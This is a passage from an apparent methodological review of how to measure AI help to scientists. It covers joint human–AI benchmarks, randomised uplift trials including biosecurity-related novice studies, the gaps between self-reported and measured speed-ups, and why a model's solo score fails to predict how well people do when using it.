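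The evaluators "carefully selected" the questions to cover several subfields, but they don't say whether they looked at GPT-5's answers first. This matters because GPT-5's score of zero is surprising. *ReThinker* (2026) reports that Grok-4, another strong model of that period, scored about 25.4% on the exam's text-only questions. A model with that success rate would miss all ten of a random set of questions about 5% of the time. GPT-5 is a different model and the computer science questions may be harder than average, so the zero could reflect its real ability on such questions or bad luck. A zero would also be expected if someone had picked questions that GPT-5 had already failed.

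The joint sessions also gave the model more chances to find the right answer. GPT-5 gave one answer when it worked alone, but with a participant it proposed three lines of reasoning in every round, and the participant chose among them or asked for changes. If each line had an independent 30% chance of reaching the right answer, at least one of the three would do so 66% of the time.

One published session shows how this can happen. The question is about two rivals who each choose between resting, cycling and running, assuming that the other reasons identically. Alone, GPT-5 concluded that both would rest, for a payoff of 0. In the joint session, its first reply contained the accepted answer, 5/8, before the participant had typed anything. The participant asked whether this was a question about Nash equilibrium, a different idea that gives 0. GPT-5 explained the difference, and the participant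 decided to submit GPT-5's answer.

In the other published session, about which coloured balls a man can see from a doorway, the participant chose one of the model's approaches and told the model to consider height. This may have been a real contribution. The evaluators could have tested this by running GPT-5 alone again after choosing the questions, with three lines of reasoning per round and the same number of rounds.

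Selecting problems by the pair's gain causes a similar error. Suppose a person has a 50% chance of solving each problem, with or without AI, and the evaluator pilots each problem with one person alone and one pair. On about a quarter of the problems, the pair will succeed and the person alone will fail by chance. An evaluator who keeps only those problems will see a gain of 100 percentage points in the pilot and can expect none in the main experiment. The evaluator therefore needs new participants to confirm that a problem meets a minimum gain such as δ.

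### Written guidance and live help

Instead of looking for tasks that need a human, an evaluator can give the model the same task with different amounts of human help. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *ASI-Bench*, did this with 60 research projects in 11 fields, from astronomy to robotics. An agent, meaning a language model that can write and run code, receives data and has to produce results that a program can score. The data and scoring stay the same, but the instructions contain more or less guidance. The table shows averages for 18 combinations of model and agent software:

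| Written guidance | Average score (out of 100) | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| Full method and procedure | 50.91 | 4.35 million |
| Method only, without the procedure | 29.10 | 6.91 million |
| Goal and data only | 26.62 | about 5.4 million |

One project asks the agent to predict how a two-dimensional pattern will change. The fullest instructions give the governing equation, a way to represent it on a computer and the formulas for each step forward in time. The middle version describes the type of equation and suggests numerical methods. The shortest version gives only the observations and the goal. Adding irrelevant information to the shortest version, to make a fourth, made almost no difference (26.99).

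About 90% of the loss came from removing the procedure. Knowing the method without the procedure added only 2.5 points, and agents used more tokens than when they had no method. Zhou and colleagues suggest that knowing only the method commits the agent to a direction but leaves it to work out all the details. By this measure, a physicist who suggests a spectral method without explaining how to apply it has not helped much.

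Scores varied widely between systems. The best, GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning setting, scored 51.60 when given only the goal and data, slightly more than the average system scored with full guidance. Even this system gained about 20 points from full guidance, reaching 71.78.

That gain doesn't measure what a live collaborator would add, because the people who wrote the guidance already knew a working solution. Their advice was correct, complete and available before the work began. In the pattern project, it included the equation that the agent otherwise had to discover, which a physicist starting a new project wouldn't have. *ASI-Bench* also has no human-alone arm, and its scores don't count the time it took to write the guidance.

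Written guidance gives every system the same help, so none can score higher because it had a better partner. The evaluator can also measure separately how much a procedure helps and how much a method's name helps, which would be difficult in a conversation where the physicist might mention both. And the test is easy to repeat with the next model.

A live session also tests whether the physicist and the model can work out what help is needed, which fixed instructions can't test. The physicist might look at an early plot, notice that energy isn't conserved and tell the model to change the time step. The model might ask about a units convention that nobody wrote down. If the physicist misremembers the convention, the model might accept the wrong answer.

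*PersonaScienceBench* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adapts 200 tasks from five benchmarks, including 40 from *ASI-Bench*, for an agent and a simulated researcher (a language model that plays the human partner). In the *ASI-Bench* tasks, the agent sees only the objective, and the simulated researcher has the guidance on methods. The agent proposes an approach, the researcher reviews it, and they later go over the result.

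In tasks from one of the five benchmarks, Wu, Zhang and colleagues also counted how many of the necessary missing facts the agent obtained. Claude Haiku 5.5 obtained 92% of them and Gemini 3.7 Flash 75%, yet Gemini scored higher across the whole set of tasks, about 48 points to 34. An agent can apparently be good at getting information and still do worse science. But no real researchers took part. Each model also played the researcher it worked with, so a weak agent had a weak partner, which makes the comparison less reliable.

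### Why joint tasks expire

A task that needs both a human and an AI today may need only the AI next year. In *CentaurEval*, the pair had to beat the 18.89% that humans scored alone to show synergy. If a newer model scored 40% alone, a pair using it would have to beat 40%. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the need for collaboration is "model-relative". They tested models available in July 2025, and most of their templates would probably fail the same screening today.

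Solo benchmarks also become outdated. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, dropped the graduate-level science test GPQA Diamond from its main index in September because models had saturated it. Replacing a solo benchmark requires new questions, and replacing a joint one also requires new measurements with people. Luo and colleagues paid their participants about $1,800 in total, but a week with 45 physicists would cost far more.

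The simplest precaution is to screen the tasks again with each new model, and to publish every joint score with the model's name and the date. The share of tasks that still pass is a useful result because it shows how quickly the need for a human is disappearing. Templates and private test questions help against models that have memorised the answers, but they don't stop a better model from solving a new version.

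An evaluator can also take problems as they come up in real work, rather than selecting ones that AI fails to solve. First Proof does this with questions from mathematicians' unpublished research. The AI will solve some of the problems alone, and the results will show how often a human helps. There still seems to be plenty of work where a human can help. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), none of six models met the standard that the research group Epoch AI sets for its own employees.

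A more lasting solution is to build the task around information that only the human has. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) reverses *CentaurEval*'s entry rule by scoring a model only on tasks that it can solve alone when it has all the facts. In one group of tasks, a teammate has the deciding fact but doesn't realise that it matters. The flagship models of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic succeeded in 74% to 94% of these tests, but in only 37% to 56% when that teammate became upset and withdrew. The teammates were scripts and other language models, so the results may not carry over to people.

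Tasks that depend on a fact only the partner knows should need both parties for longer, because better reasoning can't always replace that fact. They can still become too easy if every model learns to ask the right question. An AI without the fact will usually fail, so the evaluator should instead compare the pair with an AI that has all the facts in writing. The difference shows how much the pair lost by having to talk.

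Scientists often know relevant facts that their data files don't record. A biologist may know, for example, that the lab excluded certain samples because a freezer failed. If the biologist could have written this down in one line, the task mainly tests whether the model asks. The task is a better test of joint work if the biologist realises only after seeing the model's first analysis that the freezer failure matters.

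## Randomised trials of AI help in science

In a randomised controlled trial, chance decides which scientists get the AI. If scientists chose for themselves, those who chose AI might also be more skilled, better funded or keener on the problem, and an evaluator could mistake the effects of those advantages for the effect of the AI. If a randomised trial is large enough, the two groups are alike on average in everything else, so a clear difference in their results probably comes from the AI. Most of these trials have only a human-alone arm and a human-with-AI arm, so they can measure uplift but not synergy.

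### How a trial works

In summer 2025, the research organisation Active Site ran a randomised trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, to test whether language models help beginners complete laboratory tasks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 153 beginners spent eight weeks on five tasks without a teacher. The result matters for biosecurity as well as education, because a model that can help a beginner learn these skills might also help someone who intends harm.

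Active Site recruited participants around Boston through universities, social media and community events, and excluded anyone with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Four in five recruits were undergraduates. Everyone then took the same four-hour course on using language models, including the people who would later work without them. Giving the course only to the AI arm would have mixed the effect of the AI with the effect of the extra teaching.

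An independent statistician assigned 77 people to the AI arm and 76 to the control arm, using random numbers that a US government agency publishes at fixed times. Active Site had registered in advance which times it would use, so nobody could repeat the draw to get groups they preferred.

The control arm could use the ordinary internet, including search engines, online textbooks and videos. Active Site blocked chatbots, AI search summaries, email and messaging, and let participants read discussion forums but not post in them. The AI arm had the same internet access plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The trial measured the effect of adding AI to internet access. The effect would probably have been larger if the control arm had been limited to textbooks, and smaller if it could have asked an experienced colleague.

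Participants inevitably knew whether they had a chatbot, but the assessors who judged their work did not. Two coordinators, who took no part in the scoring or analysis, collected the samples, mixed those from both arms and passed them on under code names. An assessor who hoped that AI would help therefore could not score the AI arm more generously.

A trial with five tasks, several measures of speed and many ways of grouping the participants will often show some difference by chance. Before work began, Active Site therefore publicly registered its main outcome, the share of people who completed the three core tasks. It registered the detailed analysis plan later, but before the analysts learned who had been in which arm. By then it had lowered the pass mark for one task and replaced its statistical test with one better suited to small numbers. Such changes would look suspicious if the analysts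 had already seen the results for each arm.

The main analysis included all 153 people and counted the 25 who left early or missed too many sessions as not having finished. Leaving out those 25 could have biased the comparison. For example, if the weakest members of the control arm had given up, the people who remained would have made working without AI look easier than it was.

### What the Active Site result rules out

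Four people in the AI arm completed the core workflow (5.2%), against five in the control arm (6.6%). There were weak signs of partial benefit, as the AI arm had higher success rates on four of the five tasks. The clearest gap was on a task that 68.8% of the AI arm completed, against 55.3% of the control arm. A gap at least that large in the AI arm's favour would occur about 6% of the time if AI made no difference. The AI arm also finished that task about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, more people reached the step in the AI arm than in the control arm.

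They then pooled all five tasks in a statistical model, which estimated that success on a typical task was 1.4 times as likely with AI (95% range 0.74 to 2.62). They chose this model after seeing how few people had finished, so the estimate is a good reason to run another trial but weak evidence by itself.

Before reading the main result as "AI doesn't help", it is worth working out how large an effect the trial could have detected. For two arms of n people each, the smallest difference that a trial will reliably detect is roughly:

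p₂ − p₁ = (1.645 + 1.282) × √{[p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n}

Here p₁ is the success rate without AI and p₂ is the rate with it. The value 1.645 limits false alarms to 5% in a test that looks only for improvement, as this one did. The value 1.282 gives the trial a 90% chance of detecting a real effect, which was Active Site's target. With p₁ = 0.066 and n = 76, the two sides are equal when p₂ is about 0.23:

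2.927 × √[(0.062 + 0.177) / 76] = 0.164 = 0.23 − 0.066

The trial could reliably detect only a rise from 6.6% to about 23%, roughly a 3.5-fold increase. An approximate calculation, assuming a test for change in either direction and an 80% chance of detection, gives about 22%. Hong and colleagues' test is somewhat stricter than this approximation when so few people succeed, so the real threshold was probably a little higher. They estimate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the rate to about 12%.

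The tasks were much harder than Active Site had expected. It had planned for 18.8% of the control arm and 40.4% of the AI arm to finish. With a base rate of 6.6%, a trial would need about 350 people in each arm to detect a doubling with 90% reliability.

Confidence intervals, unlike the power calculation, show which effects the trial's data exclude. With AI, 4 of 77 participants succeeded, compared with 5 of 76 without it, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 10 percentage points worse with AI to about 7 points better. Before the trial, a group of subject experts and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 27.0% with AI and 12.0% without, a gain of 15 points. The data exclude a gain that large, but they don't exclude the predicted ratio of 2.25, because the confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62. Success remained rare among beginners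 using the models of mid-2025, but AI may still have doubled the number who succeeded.

### What can go wrong

The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for over a year, according to a post by one of its leaders for METR, a research group that measures AI capabilities. Four new frontier models came out during the trial. Participants got access to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 partway through, so the result reflects a changing mix of models.

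Models often change during studies of AI help. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run such studies in fields from biology to law. One noticed that a model had begun to refuse requests it used to accept, although its name hadn't changed. If an update reaches the whole AI arm at once, the comparison with the control arm is still fair, but the evaluator no longer knows which model produced the effect. If some participants finish before the update and others start after it, the evaluator can't easily tell differences between people from differences between models. The interviewees wanted developers to keep a fixed version available for the length of a study.

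Another threat is that people in the control arm may use AI anyway. One interviewee compared this with a drug trial, where patients in the control group usually can't get the new drug. Participants in an AI trial only need a phone to use AI. This leakage normally makes the AI look less useful than it is. If AI raises the success rate by 20 percentage points but a quarter of the control arm secretly uses it, the trial will measure a gain of about 15 points.

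Active Site supplied the laptops and phones, blocked AI services and kept the two arms in separate rooms. Even so, 4 of the 76 people in the control arm later reported occasional AI use. Excluding them didn't change the conclusions. After a study, other evaluators offer an "amnesty" that lets participants admit to breaking the rules without losing their pay.

AI help can also spread between colleagues in different arms. A chemist in the AI arm might share an analysis script made with AI with a chemist in the control arm. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends assigning whole groups to an arm when their members are likely to share help. For science, that could mean assigning laboratories instead of individuals. The evaluator then needs many laboratories, because ten chemists who work together provide less independent evidence than ten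 from separate laboratories.

People also differ in how well they use AI. One interviewee expected little benefit for somebody who had never used a chatbot, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of practice. An evaluator can measure this skill beforehand and balance it between the arms, or train everyone. The better choice depends on what the trial is for. A laboratory deciding whether to buy a system this year needs to know how its present staff would perform with it. A government worried about misuse may need to know what people could do after several years of practice, which a trial with today's users can easily underestimate.

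Participants' expectations are harder to control. The guidelines warn that people who know they weren't given the AI may lose heart, which would exaggerate its benefit. They may instead work harder to prove they don't need it, which would hide some of the benefit. Blinding the assessors doesn't prevent either reaction, because both change the work itself.

For new claims about the effects of AI, the guidelines also recommend that a result should have less than a 0.5% probability of arising by chance if the AI has no effect, instead of the usual 5%. By the formula above, a trial that tests for change in either direction would then need almost 700 people per arm to detect a doubling from 6.6%. Finding out whether AI helps one kind of scientist more than another typically takes about four times as many people as finding the average effect. Evaluators of expert work will rarely find that many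 participants, so they may have to accept weaker evidence or combine several small trials. No one has yet tested in practice whether following the guidelines produces better studies.

### Biology tasks on a computer

The AI company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found a much larger benefit from AI for work done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices questions and programming tasks from eight biology-related benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Participants in the AI arm could use several leading models, mostly from the same generation as those in the Active Site trial.

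In a trial by Zhang and colleagues, accuracy was about 5% among novices with only the internet and just over 17% among novices with AI, or about 3.5 times as high. Zhang and colleagues report that the AI group was 4.16 times as accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, which compares the number of right answers per wrong answer in each group. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 2.63 to 6.87, so the gain is very unlikely to be due to chance.

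The study also tested models alone, and they often did better than the novices using them. On a molecular biology test, a model alone scored 49% and the assisted novices scored 25%. On LAB-Bench, a set of questions about practical biology research, the scores were 61% and 42%.

The main exception was *Humanity's Last Exam*, on which the assisted novices scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%. But a few participants had found questions from this benchmark posted in full online, so Zhang and colleagues stopped collecting data on it early. The novices also had more time, several models to compare and a research tool that could search the web. The higher score is therefore weak evidence that the novices themselves added something.

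Assisted novices outscored experts without AI on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. This comparison isn't entirely fair either, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The study was also only partly randomised. It randomly assigned the 47 participants with technical backgrounds, who did the long programming and design tasks, to work with or without AI. The other 10, who answered the shorter questions, alternated between the two conditions. This allows each person's results with AI to be compared with their own results without it, but results from ten people depend heavily on which ten took part.

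Even with these reservations, a gain of this size is hard to explain away. An evaluator who saw only this study would probably have expected a clear benefit in the Active Site laboratory too. But on a computer, a participant could submit a correct answer from the model directly, while in the laboratory somebody still had to carry it out.

### AI feedback on 31,000 preprints

Both biology studies recruited novices. A much larger experiment studied working researchers, but it measured a much smaller part of their work. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) took 31,020 preprints (papers that researchers post online, often before peer review) from the first half of 2024 and randomly chose 15,542 of them to receive AI feedback. Each chosen paper's authors got an email with a link to a private page containing a language model's review of the paper, suggestions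 for other titles and a grammar check. The other papers' authors received nothing.

Over the next month, papers in the feedback group averaged 0.044 revisions each, compared with 0.039 in the control group. The difference was statistically significant. Wang and colleagues report it as a 12.55% relative increase; in absolute terms, it is about one extra revision for every 200 papers. The average includes papers whose authors never opened the page, so the effect on those who read the feedback was probably larger.

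A revision doesn't always improve a paper. Correcting an error in a proof, adding a paragraph to satisfy an irrelevant criticism and replacing a clear title with a vague one would each count as one revision. A program that classified the edits found signs of more changes to content and little difference in surface edits, but changes to content can also make a paper worse.

To find out whether the papers improved, experts would have to judge them without knowing which authors had received feedback. They would need a random sample from both groups, including papers that nobody revised. Judging only revised papers would lose the benefit of random assignment, because it would compare authors who responded to an AI's comments with authors who revised for their own reasons.

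The email may also have had an effect regardless of its contents. It might have reminded authors to upload corrections that were already waiting for a paper they had posted three months earlier. Wang and colleagues considered sending the control group an email without feedback but worried that people would dismiss it as spam. They think a reminder is unlikely to explain the whole result, because authors in the feedback group also used slightly more AI in their later papers. A program estimated that a language model wrote 15.0% of the text in their later abstracts, compared with 14.2% in the control group's. This difference may show that the authors took an interest in the tool, but it isn't evidence that the tool's advice was good.

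The increase in revisions was statistically significant among authors outside English-speaking countries, early-career authors and those with less-cited work, but not among their counterparts. People with fewer colleagues to ask could plausibly gain the most from AI feedback. But an effect can be significant in one group and not in another even when it is nearly the same size in both, so the difference between groups needs to be tested directly.

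### What people report and what trials measure

Most claims about how much AI speeds up science come from asking scientists. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Google and Google DeepMind with MIT FutureTech and others, surveyed more than 600 of them. On average, the scientists reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. They also reported that their backlog of untested hypotheses was growing and that they spent a lot of time checking the AI's output.

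To estimate how many hours AI saved, a scientist has to imagine doing the same work without it. A trial of 16 experienced software developers in early 2025 suggests that people can get this badly wrong. The developers worked on their own open-source projects, and METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% (METR's 2026 update), yet the developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster.

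That trial is now mainly useful as a warning about self-reports, because AI tools have improved so much since. METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial were 18% faster with AI, and the 47 new developers were 4% faster. Neither speedup was statistically significant.

METR thinks these figures probably understate the benefit. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. The trial therefore left out many of the tasks on which AI would have helped most. The same could easily happen in science, since a physicist who expects a model to finish a calculation overnight won't want to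 risk spending a month on it by hand.

In the spring of 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including researchers, academics and PhD students. Their median estimates were that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Speed can increase more than value because AI makes it easy to do things that were never worth much effort. For example, a researcher might build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week without bringing the project much closer to an answer. Counting hours saved can overstate the benefit in the same way if the scientist would never have spent those hours on the task without AI.

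Even the estimates of value may be too high. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. Seven people reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions about value. METR could examine the public work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so enthusiasts may have been more likely to take part.

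By comparison, the second trial's 18% reduction in time would make a developer about 1.2 times as fast. The gap between 1.2 and 3 shows how little anyone can conclude from a self-reported speed-up alone. It doesn't measure how much people exaggerate, because the figures come from different people, tasks and months, and the trial missed some of the most enthusiastic users.

Over the eight weeks of the Active Site trial, participants without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those who had it came to think it was helping less.

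*Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024), by a doctoral student at MIT, should not count as evidence, because MIT announced in May 2025 that it had no confidence in the paper's data or findings. The paper described a company that had introduced an AI tool in random order to more than 1,000 materials scientists, who supposedly discovered 44% more materials with it. Journalists and economists had cited the result widely.

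### The shortage of trials with experts

Excluding that paper, only a handful of public trials have randomised AI help among people who already do research. The preprint experiment is by far the largest, but it randomised papers rather than people, and the authors received one set of comments instead of working with the AI. In a biosecurity trial that OpenAI published in 2024, 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students did written tasks with either the internet alone or the internet and GPT-4. On a ten-point scale, accuracy with GPT-4 was 0.88 points higher among the biologists and 0.25 points higher among the students, but neither difference was statistically significant.

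Anthropic has since reported larger gains among PhD-level biologists on written tasks. Companies usually publish such results in the documents that accompany a new model, which can leave out important details of the method. One person Paskov and colleagues interviewed complained that it was often impossible to tell whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice exam or made a detailed plan.

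No published trial seems to have randomly assigned experienced scientists to do laboratory work with or without a modern language model. Novices are easier to recruit and cost less. Another interviewee wanted to study lawyers but settled for law students because practising lawyers' time was too expensive. Success is also harder to define for experts. The Active Site novices followed established procedures, so assessors could check their work against known results. If an expert tries something new and fails, the evaluator may not know whether anyone could have succeeded.

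Results from novices could overstate or understate how much AI helps experts. An experienced biologist is more likely to notice when a model gives bad advice, and can ask it more precise questions. But the biologist already knows much of what a novice would have to ask, so may have less to gain.

Evaluators could make expert trials more practical by randomising tasks instead of people, as METR did with developers. A dozen physicists could each list 20 calculations they needed to do, and a random draw would decide which ones they did with AI. This compares each physicist with themselves, so differences in ability matter much less. Before the draw, the physicists would have to settle the list and commit to finishing every calculation on it, with or without AI.

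An institution could also run a trial during the delays that happen anyway when it introduces a new system. One interviewee pointed out that companies often can't give everyone access at once. A university could draw lots to decide which laboratories go first, then compare them with the ones still waiting. The waiting laboratories would keep using the models they already had, so the university would learn what the new system adds to those models, but not how much AI helps compared with working without it.

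## Why a model's solo score does not predict the joint result

A university choosing a model before running such a trial will probably look at solo scores. But people often get less out of a model than you would expect from its solo score, as the assisted novices did in the computer-based biology trial, and sometimes they get more. Following one question from the scientist to the model and back shows how this can happen.

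### From the question to the accepted answer

Suppose a physicist needs the energy levels of an atom in a weak magnetic field. A benchmark question would state the field strength, the units and the approximation to use. A physicist working with the model has to supply all of this and may leave something out because it seems too obvious to mention. If the physicist doesn't say that the field is weak, the model may give a correct solution to a different problem. But the physicist may also mention something no benchmark question would include, such as that a student who tried the same method last year got meaningless results near zero field.

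On a benchmark, the model has to give a definite answer. In conversation, it may give a general explanation, ask a question, or describe three methods and leave the choice to the physicist. A question can make up for an incomplete request, but a list of methods is useful only if the physicist can tell which one is right.

The physicist then reads the reply and decides what to check and what to accept. A careful physicist may notice a missing factor of two and ask again, which gives the model a second attempt it wouldn't get on a benchmark. The same physicist may reject a correct formula because it doesn't match what they half remember from a textbook, or accept a wrong one because it looks neat.

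For problems with a known answer, these steps combine into a simple formula:

P(pair is right) = r × a + (1 − r) × c

Here r is the chance that the right answer appears somewhere in the model's replies, a is the chance that the person then submits it, and c is the chance that the person gets the problem right when the model's replies don't contain the answer. The solo score affects r but doesn't determine it, and it gives no information about a or c.

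The model from the earlier example solves 50 of 100 problems alone. If one physicist's good questions raise r to 0.60, and if a is 0.95 and c is 0.20, the pair scores 0.57 + 0.08 = 0.65. If another physicist's vague questions lower r to 0.40, and if a is 0.90 and c is 0.15, the pair scores 0.36 + 0.09 = 0.45. The same model therefore produces synergy with the first physicist and negative synergy with the second.

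### Benchmark questions turned into conversations

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) measured the difference directly. Crowd workers used a chatbot to help them answer 396 questions on mathematics, conceptual physics and moral reasoning from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark. The chatbot was either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, both now far behind the best models. The dataset contains 7,336 conversations, some from pilot studies.

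In the main study, each of 650 workers answered 3 questions alone and 9 with a chatbot, and earned a small bonus for every right answer. Random assignment determined whether they tried each of the nine alone first or went straight to the chatbot. They had to send it at least one real message but could otherwise use it however they liked.

Chang and colleagues also ran each model alone 50 times per question. When the model could reply only with a letter, as on many benchmarks, its accuracy differed from the pair's by 21 percentage points on average. When it could reply freely, as a chatbot does, the difference fell to 10 points. About half of the gap therefore came from the answer format. An evaluator who wants to know what people add or lose should compare the pair with the model's free replies.

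GPT-4o outscored Llama by 25 points when the models worked alone. Its lead shrank to 9 points with workers who went straight to the chatbot and to 5 points with those who had tried the question first. That gap is still large enough to affect which model a laboratory buys.

Solo scores also did poorly at predicting which questions the pairs would get right. The correlation between the model's accuracy and the pair's accuracy on each question was about 0.45. It would have been at least 0.88 if the workers had just been passing on the model's usual answers. Adding the workers' accuracy without AI to the prediction raised the correlation to between 0.55 and 0.63, so the two solo scores together explained only 30% to 40% of the variation between questions. Some of the remaining variation is noise, because a limited number of workers answered each question.

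Chang and colleagues had another copy of GPT-4o label what happened in each conversation. Only 34% followed the pattern a benchmark assumes, in which the worker repeats the question almost word for word, the model answers, and the worker submits that answer.

They then looked at more than 300 conversations in which a pair wrongly answered a question that GPT-4o had answered correctly in all 50 solo runs. In 36% of them, the model gave the right answer and the worker didn't use it. In the other 64%, the model gave either a wrong answer (21%) or no clear answer (43%), so most of the loss was in r. Workers had often asked a related but different question, for instance by leaving out part of a mathematics problem.

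People also helped the models with questions that the models nearly always got wrong alone. Chang and colleagues looked at questions that a model had answered correctly in fewer than 10% of its 50 solo runs, so one unlucky attempt couldn't explain the failure. In nearly half of the conversations where a pair got one of these questions right, the model had supplied the right answer, apparently helped by something in the worker's wording or follow-up questions. In the rest, the worker got there without a right answer from the model, though some workers will have guessed correctly, since a random guess among four options is right a quarter of the time.

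Gains were much more common with Llama, the weaker model. Pairs using Llama did better than Llama alone on 44% of the questions and worse on 39%. Pairs using GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone on 15% and worse on 57%. This fits the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which people added most when they were stronger than the AI.

### Medical advice for the public

A much larger gap appeared when people had to work out for themselves which facts mattered. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK short descriptions of an illness, written as if it were happening to them. The ten cases ranged from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. Participants chose the care they needed on a five-step scale, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered.

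Bean and colleagues randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to use whatever they normally would at home, which for most people was a search engine or a trusted health website. They also gave each case directly to the models. The results show how much the pairs lost at each stage:

| Stage | Share that named at least one relevant condition |
|---|---|
| Model alone, given the full case | 94.9% |
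| Model in conversation with a participant | 65.7% to 73.2%, depending on the model |
| Participant's final answer after using a model | less than 34.5% |

The odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high for people without a model as for people with one. The models alone chose the right care in 56.3% of cases, while people using them did so in less than 44.2%, about the same as people without a model.

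The pairs lost about 26 percentage points before the model gave its suggestions and at least 34 points afterwards. In the formula, r was about 0.69 and a can't have been much above one-half. In *ChatBench*, however, most of the loss came before the model's answer. An evaluator therefore can't get the joint score by subtracting a standard amount from the solo score.

The loss before the answer came partly from users' incomplete descriptions. Bean and colleagues read a sample of 30 conversations in full, and 16 of them began with a message that left out necessary information. The models were also inconsistent. Two people described nearly the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain, and the model told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to get emergency care.

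The loss after the model's answer came from how participants chose among its suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were right. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were right, which is little better than picking from the models' suggestions at random.

The scoring may exaggerate the gap in naming conditions. An answer counted as right if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, with no penalty for wrong ones. Participants named only 1.33 conditions on average, so a model that gave a longer list had a better chance of including a right one. The choice of care doesn't have this problem, because each answer had to be a single option, and the gap there was still at least 12 points.

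Models' scores on exam questions did not predict the joint result any better. Bean and colleagues selected multiple-choice questions about the same conditions from a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on these questions while the people using it scored below 20%.

These participants were not experts, and a doctor would know which symptoms to mention and which suggestions to ignore. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a 2026 trial with 68 students, found that students put the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases with a language model, compared with 32.4% without one. Medical training may well explain why the two trials had such different results, but the cases were different too, so the comparison can't prove it.

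Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024 and think newer models could either close the gap or widen it. Models about a year newer did not fully close the gap in the biology trial.

### Who takes the lead, and at what cost

A better model might lose less if it relied on its partner at the right times. *Who Takes the Lead?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a simple game. A model and a person each control a figure in the same small maze, and they win when either figure reaches the exit. On each turn, the model either moves its own figure or gives the turn to the person, and it can suggest a direction. The researchers chose the starting positions, so they knew which figure was closer to the exit and should move.

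The last three columns show how often the model gave the first turn to the person:

| Model | Mazes solved alone | Model closer | Equal distance | Person closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 98% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| Command A+ | 100% | 5% | 2.5% | 77.5% |
| Command R | 22% | 30% | 55% | 42.5% |

Whether Command R gave the person the first turn depended little on who was closer, while the three stronger models usually involved the person when that helped and hardly ever otherwise. Averages over the three situations don't show this difference. Command R gave the person the first turn 42.5% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 27.5%, so an evaluator who looked only at these averages might call Command R the better collaborator.

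In the maze study, the solo score did predict something about collaboration, but the evidence is thin because the study included only four models and four human players, all of whom helped write the paper. The maze is also an easy case because the model sees the whole map and both figures, while the person sees only the area around their own figure, so the model never has to find out what the person knows. A model working with a physicist isn't shown which of them understands the boundary conditions better. Even in the maze, Command A+, which solved every maze alone, failed to finish in time in 12.5% of the games in which the person started closer.

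Pairs that produce equally good work can also demand very different amounts of effort from the human. Imai, İnan and Alikhani (2026), in *From Task Success to Productive Success*, subtract this effort from the quality of the result:

productivity = z(quality) − z(cost)

cost = tokens the person writes + 0.5 × tokens the model writes

The z means each quantity is measured in standard deviations above or below the average for that task. The model's tokens count for half because reading is usually faster than writing. A session with quality one standard deviation above average and a weighted token count two above average scores −1, which ranks it below a session that is average on both, even though its result was better.

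Imai and colleagues applied this to sessions in which people planned trips, analysed tables, summarised research literature or made charts from data. Among the travel plans rated highest for quality, effort ranged from 854 to 60,324 tokens, a 70-fold difference. They ranked sessions rather than models, so they haven't shown that counting effort would change the order of models on a leaderboard. But it easily could if one model needed much more supervision than another to reach the same quality.

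Longer sessions tended to go with better work in the literature summaries (a correlation of 0.55) but worse work in the chart task (−0.48). A fixed penalty for long conversations would therefore punish a physicist for arguing through an idea with the model, even if the argument improved the paper.

Imai and colleagues also found that in the most productive sessions, the model used 44% of its turns to ask probing questions, compared with 27% in the least productive. They suggest that models should clarify things early so that people don't have to correct them later. This is plausible, but the model averaged 1.81 such questions per session in both groups. The percentages differ because the productive sessions were shorter, and the productivity score rewards shorter sessions. To test the suggestion, someone would have to make a model ask earlier and see whether the results improve.
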